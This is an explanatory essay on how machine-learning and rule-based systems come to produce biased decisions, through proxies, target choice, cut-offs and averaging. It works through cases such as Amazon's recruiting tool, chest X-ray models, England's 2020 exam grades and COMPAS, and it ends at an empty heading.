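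Suppose two people each have two past arrests. In Ann's neighbourhood the police make an arrest for one offence in five, and in Bob's for one in ten, so Ann has probably committed about 10 offences and Bob about 20. Suppose also that people's behaviour tends to move halfway back towards the average, here 15 offences. Ann will then commit 12.5 offences in the next period and Bob 17.5, but Ann can expect 2.5 arrests (12.5 × 0.2) and Bob only 1.75 (17.5 × 0.1). A program given their neighbourhoods will correctly predict more arrests for Ann, and a court that reads this as a forecast of crime will wrongly conclude that she will commit more offences than Bob. Without the neighbourhoods, the program would give them the same score, which is closer to the truth.

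Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, designers should leave out a feature if, among people alike on the other features, it goes up with the stand-in and down with the real outcome, or the reverse. Data can show how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but usually not how it relates to crime, because nobody records every crime. Designers therefore have to rely on a theory of how the police work.

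### Average accuracy

Designers also have to define a good fit for the learning program. The lender's program used squared gaps, and others use the proportion of correct predictions. Both measures combine everyone's results, so a large group affects the score more than a small one does.

Stinson shows the effect with k-means, a standard program for sorting data points into clusters. The designer chooses the number of clusters, and the program places a centre for each to minimise the sum of the squared distances from the points to their centres. Suppose the designer uses it to sort nine people on a line into two clusters. Four members of a larger group are at 0, four more are at 10, and the only member of a smaller group is at 25.

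One option is to give each group its own centre. The larger group's centre is at 5, so all eight of its members are 5 away. The person at 25 has her own centre and adds nothing, so the total squared distance is 8 × 5² = 200. The other option is to split the larger group. One centre is at 0, and the other is at 13, the average position of the four people at 10 and the one at 25. The total is 4 × 3² + 12² = 180. The program picks this option because 180 is less than 200. Everyone in the larger group is then within 3 of a centre, but the person in the smaller group is 12 away.

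Stinson credits the example's original form to Ghadiri and colleagues, who corrected the problem in 2021 by changing what the program minimises. Their version calculates the average squared distance for each group and makes the higher average as small as possible. Splitting the larger group leaves the person at 25 with a squared distance of 144, while giving each group its own centre leaves the larger group with an average of 25, so the program now chooses separate centres.

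The same thing can happen with predictions. If 90% of applicants belong to a majority,

overall accuracy = 0.9 × (accuracy for the majority) + 0.1 × (accuracy for the minority).

If the majority makes up 90% of the population, a model that is right about 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority is 91.5% accurate overall. A model that is right about 90% of each group is 90% accurate. A designer who maximises overall accuracy will reject the second model, because one percentage point for the majority counts as much as nine for the minority.

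This conflict arises only if different things predict success in the two groups and the program can't learn both patterns, either because it is too simple or because it was trained on too few people from the minority. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer with a few excellent older workers whose backgrounds differ from those of its many excellent younger ones. The program is likely to learn mostly to recognize the backgrounds of good younger workers.

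Stinson accepts that maximising average accuracy makes sense when most people cluster around one middle value, but finds it harder to justify when people form several clusters or many are far from the middle. Designers calibrated blood oxygen monitors for lighter skin, and the devices often miss dangerous oxygen levels in people with dark skin. Stinson thinks the designers should also have aimed to miss as few of these cases as possible.

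### The cut-off score

After training, somebody has to decide what score is high enough. In the loan example, people who paid every bill but had moved recently score 76, and the lender refuses them because the cutoff is 80. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of repayment, and the lender earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $400 on one that isn't. The lender then breaks even at a score of 80, since 0.8 × $100 equals 0.2 × $400.

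That calculation leaves out the harm to applicants who would have repaid but don't get a loan. If the lender counts each such refusal as a $100 harm, lending becomes the better choice whenever the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, so the bar falls to 67 and the movers get their loans. The lender has changed only whose losses it counts, not the data or the weights.

### Equally accurate models

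Designers who agree on all of this can still end up with different models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is almost never a single best model. Models with the same overall accuracy can be wrong about different people.

For example, suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. Two models each turn down everyone who would default, but also two people who would have repaid, so both are right about eight of the ten applicants. In the first model, those two people are both women, so it lends to three men and one woman. In the second, they are a man and a woman, so it lends to two men and two women.

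Models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical results for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A woman refused credit might therefore have a complaint against only the first model.

Developers normally try many combinations of features and settings to find an accurate model. Black and colleagues suggest that developers also compare outcomes across groups during this search and, among the models that perform about equally well, choose the one with the smallest disparity. Upstart, an American lending company, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than non-Hispanic white applicants. Black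 and colleagues report that the monitor then tried every possible subset of the model's features, adjusted its settings, and found models with less disparity and comparable performance.

A search for a less discriminatory model has limits. A model that makes few mistakes leaves little room to redistribute them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that the sizes of the groups and their true rates of the outcome limit the possible combinations of accuracy and disparity. They find that a model with less disparity exists in most reasonable settings. Finding one can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, but they argue that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had less disparity on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

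A model can look fair and accurate on existing records and still be useless. An extreme example is a rule that accepts every past applicant who repaid and no others, but accepts all new applicants. It is perfectly accurate on the old records and treats all new applicants the same, but no lender could use it. Designers have to judge how a model will perform on people it hasn't seen, because a good result on old data doesn't guarantee a good result on new applicants.

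This evidence undermines the defence that an accurate model had to produce the disparity. Sometimes that is true, but a designer who has never compared alternatives can't know it. Whether the law should require the comparison is a separate question.

### Johnson's argument that no algorithm is free of values

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that the learning itself is not neutral, against the view that people's values enter only through the data and the use of the results. She draws on feminist philosophers of science such as Helen Longino.

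Johnson begins with the fact that many different rules fit any set of past cases. Suppose none of the lender's 100 borrowers had moved more than once. A rule that takes off 20 points for each move fits their records exactly as well as one that takes off a single 20 points for moving at all, however many times. An applicant who has moved twice and paid every bill scores 56 under the first rule and 76 under the second. The designers can't tell from the records which rule is right, so they need some other reason to prefer one, such as simplicity. Longino argued that scientists' preferences for simple theories, or for ones that fit what they already believe, are not purely neutral, because other preferences are also reasonable and the choice can have social consequences.

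Johnson also draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Johnson applies this to software that predicts reoffending. Its designers have to weigh the harm of marking a harmless person as dangerous against the harm of missing a dangerous one, and no amount of data can settle that.

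The usual answer to Rudner is Richard Jeffrey's 1956 argument that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to other people. A designer could likewise give the lender a score of 76 and let the lender choose the cut-off. This works fairly well for that choice, but it doesn't help with the applicant who moved twice, because the designers have to choose between the two rules before they can give the lender any score. It also doesn't help with the choice of target, since a hospital that receives an accurate forecast of cost still doesn't know who is most ill.

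Johnson's argument shows that learning from data doesn't keep values out. But it doesn't follow that every algorithm is biased, if bias means systematic and unfair disadvantage. Choosing to predict illness is as much a value judgement as choosing to predict cost, yet it brought many more Black patients into the top group. A hospital might lower its threshold for further tests because it would rather frighten some healthy people than miss a cancer. That hospital is also acting on its values, and it may treat every group fairly. To show bias, a critic has to identify who loses from a particular choice and why that is unfair. Barocas sees turning a vague goal into an exact target as an opportunity, because it can force people to state the beliefs and values behind a project, which others can then dispute.

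## How the search for correlations produces bias

On 21 June 2020, Yann LeCun wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He was referring to PULSE, a machine learning (ML) program that had turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." The argument lasted a week and drew in much of the field. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reports on it, and the online magazine The Gradient collected many of the tweets.

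LeCun replied that he had never called data the only cause of bias. He listed five: the data, the features, the type of model, the quantity the program optimises, and the way people use the result. He claimed that data had become the main one. Seven years earlier, he argued, people still designed most features by hand, and this was a primary cause of bias. Newer programs learn their own features from raw inputs such as pixels, so designers have fewer chances to put their own ideas in. A program that learns from photographs needs no handwritten rule like the one at St George's that defined which surnames counted as non-Caucasian.

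Several researchers answered that design still matters. El Mahdi El Mhamdi said that a program trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared gaps, but might make more people look Black if it minimised plain gaps. The simplest case gives the opposite result. Suppose skin tone is a single number, 0 for 70 people and 1 for 30, and the program must make one guess for everybody. The best guess is 0.3 for squared gaps and 0 for plain gaps, so the minority has no effect on the guess when plain gaps are minimised. But El Mhamdi was right that the same data can give different answers. LeCun's own remedy was to show the program equal numbers of each kind of example during training, and Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this is also an algorithmic choice.

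In a talk that month, Gebru made the broader complaint that many people now understood the need for more diverse datasets but had stopped there, and that they could not ignore social and structural problems. LeCun apologised on 25 June for how he had communicated and left Twitter three days later.

The PULSE team added a note to their paper saying that the face generator behind their program produced white faces much more often than others. They cited a study in which 72.6% of artificially generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black. That supports LeCun's diagnosis of this case. But LeCun also said that PULSE made everyone look white, which is a stronger skew than the study found. Yoav Goldberg had replied to him that systems often amplify a small bias in their data.

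### A postcode that stands in for a group

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 equally qualified past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The managers hired half of A and a quarter of B. One postcode is home to 10% of A and 80% of B. The employer now uses a program to predict whom the managers would hire, based only on an applicant's postcode, with no data on group membership.

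| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the postcode | 40 hired out of 80 | 40 hired out of 160 | 80 out of 240 (33%) |
| Outside the postcode | 360 hired out of 720 | 10 hired out of 40 | 370 out of 760 (49%) |

The managers hired 45% of applicants. If the program accepts anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is above that, it accepts everyone outside the postcode and rejects everyone inside it. It therefore accepts 90% of A and 20% of B. The managers' gap of 25 percentage points grows to 70, even though the program has no information about groups and the employer may not know that the postcode matters.

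These figures depend on the assumptions that managers ignored the postcode within each group, that new applicants live where the old ones did, and that the cut-off lies between 33% and 49%. At 50%, the program would reject everybody. The figures also depend on the postcode being the only feature, whereas a real program would have others and could distinguish between applicants with the same postcode.

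The program also accepts 760 people, while the managers hired only 450. If the employer chooses 450 of the 760 by lot, 53% of A and 12% of B get jobs. An applicant from A is then 4.5 times as likely to be hired as one from B, up from twice as likely when the managers chose.

The cut-off, rather than the correlation alone, widens the gap, because it turns a 33% chance of acceptance into certain rejection and a 49% chance into certain acceptance. If the employer instead used the predictions as odds in a lottery, and accepted 33% of the people inside the postcode and 49% of those outside, it would accept 47% of A and 36% of B. That gap is smaller than the managers' own, because the postcode only partly reproduces their prejudice, since some of A live inside it and some of B live outside.

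### Deleting the protected characteristic, or using it

In this example the employer has already deleted the group from the data, which helped a little. A program given the group would predict 50% for everyone in A and 25% for everyone in B, and with the same cut-off it would accept all of A and none of B. Without the group, it accepts 90% of A and 20% of B, which is still worse than the managers.

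The employer could also delete the postcode, which would work in this example because the program would have no other clues to use. Real records contain many more. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that programs can infer patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone. The more features a program has, the more accurately it can reconstruct what the designers deleted, and the closer it gets to accepting all of A and none of B.

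A designer can do better by using the group openly while the program learns. With only the postcode, the best fit to the employer's records is

predicted chance of hiring = 48.7 − 15.4 × (lives in the postcode).

With both features, it is

predicted chance of hiring = 50 − 25 × (belongs to group B) − 0 × (lives in the postcode).

The postcode's weight falls to zero because, within each group, the managers hired the same share of people on both sides of the boundary. The designer can then score every applicant as if they belonged to the same group. Everyone gets the same score, as equally qualified people should. If the employer then fills its 450 jobs by lot, it hires 45% of each group.

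Statisticians call it omitted-variable bias when a model leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and the features correlated with it pick up its effect. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) quotes the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, who explain that a postcode can stand in for race in this way when a model leaves race out.

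The method fails if the program can also use group membership when scoring new applicants, which gives the worst result of all, 100% against 0%. The records must also include enough people from group B who live outside the postcode for the program to separate the effect of group from the effect of postcode. The method removes only the prejudice tied to group membership. If the managers had also been prejudiced against the postcode itself, its weight would stay negative, and group B would still lose more because more of its members live there.

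Even an employer whose model never uses group membership needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to check the results for bias. DUO could not do this check with its own records. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to collect data on protected characteristics for this reason.

### Proxy discrimination that nobody intends

The managers in the postcode example were prejudiced, so a defender of the program could blame them. Prince and Schwarcz are more concerned with cases where the records are accurate and nobody is prejudiced.

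One definition of proxy discrimination is a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm. Historically, this was usually deliberate. American banks and insurers that could no longer openly refuse Black customers refused to serve Black neighbourhoods instead, which is known as redlining. But a firm can find such a practice useful without knowing why.

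Their main example is a life insurer that uses a program to set its prices. The program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA genetic variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because people in the group are more likely to carry such variants. The insurer wants only to predict claims, but it is discriminating by proxy on genetic information.

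The higher prices also fall mostly on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz say that the insurer is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race. They test for proxy discrimination by adding the protected characteristic to the model and checking whether the neutral feature still predicts anything. In the postcode example, the postcode's weight went from −15.4 to 0, so it was entirely a proxy. If house moves predicted missed repayments equally well within every ethnic group, the lender's rule about movers would pass the test, even if most movers came from one group. The rule could still be unfair to them for other reasons.

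Prince and Schwarcz say that this kind of discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a trait that really does predict the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. A person who knows that the law forbids a trait may not think of looking for substitutes. A correlation search finds them automatically, since it looks for anything that improves the prediction. If regulators also forbid the obvious substitutes, such as family medical history, the program can use television habits, spending or location. Whether more data makes this better or worse depends on why the trait predicts the outcome:

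| Why the trait predicts the outcome | Example | Effect of more data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It causes the outcome | The gene for Huntington's disease | The program finds better proxies for the gene |
| It goes with a cause that nobody measures well | Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men | The proxy loses its use once sensors in cars record how people drive |
| It goes with a measurable cause missing from the data | A job needs tall people, and men are taller on average | The proxy loses its use once the employer records height |

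In practice these reasons overlap. Women live longer than men partly because of biology, partly because of habits such as smoking that an insurer could ask about, and partly for social reasons that are hard to measure. A life insurer's program that guesses customers' sex from their names or social media may be exploiting all three reasons.

"Inevitable" is too strong for a program with few features, which may be unable to infer whether someone has a gene. People can also be wrong to suspect a proxy. Car insurers say they use credit scores because people with poor credit tend to be less careful. Critics say the scores are a way of charging people by race or income, but Prince and Schwarcz think the evidence favours the insurers' explanation.

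Their argument also changes LeCun's claim, because the insurer's data may be unbiased, with a complete and accurate record of who died and when. The harm comes from a true correlation that the law forbids the insurer to use.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example from hiring is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project. In 2014 a team in Edinburgh began building software to rate applicants from one to five stars. They made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms.

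By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to treat those terms as neutral, but this did not rule out other proxies for gender. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants had, such as the ability to write particular computer languages. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés and harder for an editor to spot as proxies than "women's".

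A shortage of women in the training data does not by itself explain the penalty, though most accounts of the case blame it. If Amazon had hired the same share of women as of men, résumés containing "women's" would have succeeded at the same rate as others, however few there were, and nothing in the data would have led a program that predicted hiring to mark the word down. Perhaps Amazon had hired men at a higher rate, which would put the bias in the labels. Or perhaps the models scored résumés by their likeness to those of past applicants, most of whom were men, which would make the target a bad choice. Dastin does not report what the target was.

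The case is also weaker evidence of harm than people often assume. Dastin's sources said the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random, and that Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. They also said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

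### Race in medical images

Amazon's engineers could read the words that their models penalised, but doctors can't see the proxy in medical images. Judy Gichoya and colleagues found that programs could infer patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, though clinicians could not. The researchers could not trace the signal to any one part of the image.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero with three experienced radiologists. CheXzero had learned from X-rays and their written reports, without separate disease labels. The researchers fitted a simple formula to predict patients' race from the features it had learned. Given one Black patient and one patient of another race, the formula would pick out the Black patient 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The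 radiologists did barely better than guessing. On another set of 666 images, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. In a large collection from Boston, it was more likely to wrongly declare patients healthy if they were female, Black or under 40.

These findings do not show that the model missed disease because it had inferred race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection by training 3,456 models on the Boston images. In general, the more accurately they could predict a demographic trait from a model's features, the more the model's rate of missed disease differed between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race and missed fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age and wrongly declaring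 people healthy. They conclude that the models use demographic traits as shortcuts, meaning correlations that help prediction but have no clinical basis. But the correlation across models could have some other cause, and the researchers note that a model may contain information it doesn't use.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes some evidence against race being a very useful shortcut for diagnosis. Models trained to diagnose a single disease contained about as much information about race as a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. If race were such a useful shortcut, the diagnostic models should have contained more.

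Interventions give better evidence than correlations. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) found that altering the training images made race harder for programs to detect and improved fairness. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) mathematically erased from chest X-ray models the information that a linear formula could use to recover patients' sex, race and age. This narrowed the gaps in missed disease between age groups, which suggests that the erased information had contributed to them. Age differs from race, though, because many diseases become more common with age. A model that infers that a patient is young and leans towards "healthy" is using a real pattern, but it is more likely to miss disease in young people who are ill.

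The racial signal may have little to do with bodies. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a program trained to identify race from 15,000 X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and concludes that such programs rely largely on non-biological differences between the images. One known clue is the position used for the X-ray. The program may therefore be detecting how a hospital treats and images different patients, which could vary between hospitals.

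That would help explain why corrections for bias often fail when a model is used in a new place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that existing methods could nearly close some gaps at the original hospital without much loss of accuracy, but the results were unreliable elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic trait, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at the new one.

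### Shared cut-offs in medical models

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to the shortcut explanation in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals that record race. For each racial group, they measured how well a model ranked patients with a condition above patients without it. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any model at either hospital.

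The groups did differ in their rates of false alarms once the researchers applied a single cut-off to everyone. At one hospital, the difference was significant for 107 of the models, with a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. At the other, it was significant for 54, with a median difference of 6. The result was the same for models built on an untrained image program with random settings, so the large image collections used to train such programs can't be the whole explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the cut-off for each group before they retrain a model.

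This result doesn't rule out a racial shortcut. Suppose a model adds five points to the score of every patient whose X-ray has the signs of one group. The model still ranks patients within that group correctly, but more of the group's healthy members score above the cut-off used for all patients. This shortcut would produce the pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues found, but so would a real difference between the patients, such as how ill they were when they had the X-ray.

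Either way, a hospital could correct the difference in false alarms by setting a different cut-off for each group. It would then have to use race openly, and it would also change how many ill patients it misses in each group. As in the postcode example, much of the disparity appears when somebody turns a score into a decision.

### Bias without a biased rule

Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020) compares this process with prejudice in people. The paper begins with a simple program that sorts skis from snowboards. The program has the length and width of many labelled examples. To label a new object, it finds the five most similar examples and uses the label most of them have.

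The same program can use age to label people good or bad with computers. Suppose the new person is 70, and the five people nearest in age are 63, 68, 71, 77 and 80. If the records label all of them bad with computers except the 77-year-old, the vote is four to one and the program labels the new person bad too. The code contains only instructions to measure distances and count votes, which are harmless when it sorts skis. It has no rule that old people are bad with computers, but the program behaves as if it did. Johnson calls such a bias "truly implicit".

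The records can end up like this in several ways. The programmer may have collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching care-home residents to use social media. A prejudiced person may have labelled older people as bad with computers when they weren't. Or the records may be a fair sample of a society in which older people really are worse with computers, perhaps because nobody gave them the chance to learn. Better data collection would fix the first two problems, but not the third. As with the life insurer, LeCun's slogan applies here only if "biased data" includes accurate data about an unequal world.

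Johnson thinks some human bias may work the same way. In her example, two people rush to help their elderly colleague Jan join a video call. One believes that old people are bad with computers and says so. The other sincerely denies believing this and can't explain why she offered to help. She may hold the belief unconsciously, or she may have no such belief and react to Jan as she has learned to react to similar people. Johnson allows that minds and machines may differ in important ways. She uses "bias" for any assumption that takes us beyond our evidence, so not everything she calls bias is unfair. The visual system's assumption that light comes from above, for example, is harmless.

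If Johnson is right, looking for a biased rule to delete is the wrong approach, in people as well as programs. Someone judging an older colleague's computer skills might ignore her age but consider her trust in Fox News, whose viewers are mostly older, and end up treating her the same way. Johnson calls this the Proxy Problem. One answer is to change the examples that people or programs learn from, such as by adding more older people who are good with computers, so that age no longer helps predict computer skill.

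Removing proxies can also reduce accuracy. Johnson describes a philosophy department that hides names and judges applicants by their publications. Women write about 14 to 16% of papers in philosophy journals but make up about 25% of philosophy faculty, so relying on publications still disadvantages them. But if the department ignores publications, it loses a reasonable sign of who does good research. The postcode example avoided this dilemma only because all the applicants were equally qualified. Johnson concludes that there is no purely algorithmic solution, partly because an unequal society has also shaped the standards of accuracy. She agrees with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that ending racial injustice requires policies that take race into account.

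### The choice to search

The evidence supports much of LeCun's view. In the postcode example, the program could be biased without the employer having any opinion about group B, and nobody gave CheXzero any information about race. Changing the data would also change the result. If the managers had hired half of each group, the same program would have found no link between postcode and hiring.

But the result also depends on the design. With the same 1,000 records, the employer could accept 100% of A and none of B, 90% of A and 20% of B, 47% of A and 36% of B, or 45% of each. Stinson objects that Johnson considers only biased datasets and so sidesteps whether algorithms themselves can be biased. Even in Johnson's example, an engineer decided that age was relevant to computer skills. Learning from raw inputs removes many such decisions, as LeCun says, but somebody still has to choose the target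 and the cut-off. The designers of the hospital algorithm, for example, chose to predict cost.

Somebody also chose to search for correlations, and chose which data to search. The employer decided that its managers' past decisions were worth copying. It could have given applicants a work test, just as DUO could have picked students at random from the start. Amazon chose to look for future engineers by studying its past applicants. None of these choices requires prejudice, and the people who made them may not have foreseen the result. Some results were easier to foresee than others. An employer could easily have checked who lived in the postcode, but before Gichoya and colleagues published their findings, few hospitals had reason to suspect that an X-ray could reveal race.

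Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by a program unintentional only as long as nobody has built in a discriminatory aim and the people using the program don't know that it discriminates. By that standard, Amazon could call its models' penalty on the word "women's" unintentional until 2015, but not if it had kept using the models unchanged after that.

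## Whether a consistent and accurate procedure can be unfair

Someone can accept that designers make choices and that programs find proxies, and still deny that an accurate algorithm is biased. The lender's fitted rule gives a score of 76 to people who paid every bill but moved recently. Suppose that 76% of such people repay, whatever their ethnic group, and that most of them come from one group. That group will get fewer loans. But the lender treats its members like anyone else with the same chance of repaying, and if it lent to them at 76 while refusing others with that score, it would be deciding by ethnicity. On this view, unequal results reflect unequal facts, such as who has a secure tenancy, and altering the scores wouldn't change those facts.

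The most careful version of this argument is in Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Sharad Goel, in a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, argues that it is often better to treat people of similar risk alike than to satisfy formal definitions of fairness. The legal scholars Orly Lobel and Cass Sunstein defend algorithms, arguing that they can reduce human bias.

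*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) cites a large literature, going back to the 1950s, in which statistical instruments tend to predict more accurately than professionals do. Some studies also bear on even-handedness, which is different from accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Albright's research on judges who were free to ignore bail recommendations based on risk scores. When the recommendation was against cash bail, the judges overruled it more often for Black defendants than for white ones, though they may have known things that the scores left out. At DUO, staff turned a twofold disparity in the student-grant profile into a sixfold one. But doctors corrected a little of the bias in the hospital algorithm.

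Applying a rule consistently does very little to show that it is fair. The program at St George's penalised every foreign name by the same rule. Anyone defending the program must therefore also argue that the rule is reasonable and that the facts behind it are sound.

### A discriminatory law, faithfully applied

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), by Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, describes how researchers at Imperial College London turned a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program made up of logical rules. One rule makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a citizen or was settled there. Given the facts about a person, the program applies the rules to determine whether that person is a citizen.

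The Act counted a woman as the mother of every child she bore, but a man as the father only of his legitimate children. Suppose an unmarried couple, one British and the other a foreigner without settled status, had a child in London in 1985. Under this rule, the child was a citizen if the mother was British, but not if the father was, because the child then legally had no British parent. The program gets both cases right. Friedman and Nissenbaum conclude that the Act was biased against the illegitimate descendants of British men, and that the program was biased too, to the extent that it represented the Act accurately.

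No training data or correlation search is involved here, and nobody has made a mistake. The more accurately the program follows the Act, the more of the Act's discrimination it carries out. A defender can answer that the bias is in the law, not the program. That is a fair account of where the bias came from, and it means the right remedy is to change the law, because a programmer who quietly corrected the rule would have been giving people false legal advice. Parliament later changed the rule for children born from July 2006. But the defence doesn't help a child whom an official refuses on the program's advice.

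### A neutral rule for a scarce good

Listing Toronto's pupils alphabetically was not unfair in itself. The order mattered only because there were too few teachers, and the pupils who had to wait for one were mostly Chinese-Canadian. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identified as white. Toronto's figures will differ, but this ninefold gap gives an idea of how strongly the first letter of a surname can correlate with ethnicity.

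Accuracy is no defence here, because alphabetical order doesn't predict anything. Better data wouldn't have helped either, since the surnames were already correct. Some children had to wait, but a lottery would have spread the waiting across all groups. It would also have picked different children the next time something ran short, whereas alphabetical order makes the same children wait in every institution that uses it.

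### England's 2020 exam grades

In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), England's exam regulator explains how it produced grades for that year's cancelled exams. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. Their generous estimates would have raised the share of A-levels at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

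For most classes the regulator, Ofqual, therefore kept the teachers' ranking but replaced their proposed grades. Its model predicted how many pupils at each school would get each grade, using the school's past results in that subject and adjusting for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils, much like those of previous years, when 10% got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 15% a D, while 5% failed. The class then gets roughly two As, six Bs, eight Cs, three Ds and one fail, assigned in order of rank. The top pupil gets an A even if the teachers proposed an A*, and the bottom pupil fails even if they proposed a D. Stinson reports that some pupils fell from an A* to a C and lost places at elite universities.

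Ofqual had tested the method on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the predictions were within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students. This is a loose standard, because there are only seven possible results and it accepts any of three for most students. Ofqual also tested for effects on different social and demographic groups and reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

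There was also a serious fairness argument for adjusting teachers' grades. Some schools were more generous than others, so unadjusted grades would have rewarded pupils for having optimistic teachers. Ofqual wanted a grade to represent the same standard whatever school a pupil attended. But the adjustment had an exception for subjects in which a school had fewer than 15 pupils, counting past years as well as the current one. Statistical models are unreliable for such small numbers, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, which probably explains part of their advantage.

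Before the results came out, someone raised the main objection in an email later published by Schools Week (2021), warning that the method would judge students on their schools' earlier results "and not on individual merit", and that it would count against schools that were improving. The lender also judges people by what others did, but an exam exists to let a pupil show that she is an exception. In 2020 pupils could not show this until the autumn resits, after university places had gone. Even if the method had forecast each school's results perfectly, that would not have answered the objection of a pupil whose grade was capped by other people's results.

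The government gave way on 17 August 2020. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). That removed the cap but brought back the unfairness Ofqual had tried to prevent, since pupils with strict teachers now lost out to pupils with generous ones. Ofqual and the pupils could both say they wanted to treat like cases alike, but for Ofqual that meant a B should be worth the same everywhere, while for the pupils it meant equal work should earn an equal grade.

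### The COMPAS score

A similar disagreement arose over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that covers topics such as earlier arrests, housing, employment, drug use and crime among friends and family. The questionnaire has no question about race.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* checks the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 against their arrests for new offences within two years. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, labelled scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted both labels as predictions of re-offending, so "flagged" here means a score of 5 or more.

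| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, re-offended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not re-offend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, re-offended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not re-offend | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not re-offend, a false alarm rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. Among defendants who did re-offend, COMPAS missed 48% of those who were white and 28% of those who were Black. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

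Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, and ProPublica's own table supports this. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants re-offended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who also defended COMPAS, found that people with the same score re-offended at about the same rate whatever their race, a property called calibration.

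*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many re-offenders, which raised the overall re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the figures for how reliable a flag is. But the false alarm rate concerns only people who did not re-offend, so the extra re-offenders hardly affect it, and ProPublica's main finding still holds.

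### Why the two measures conflict

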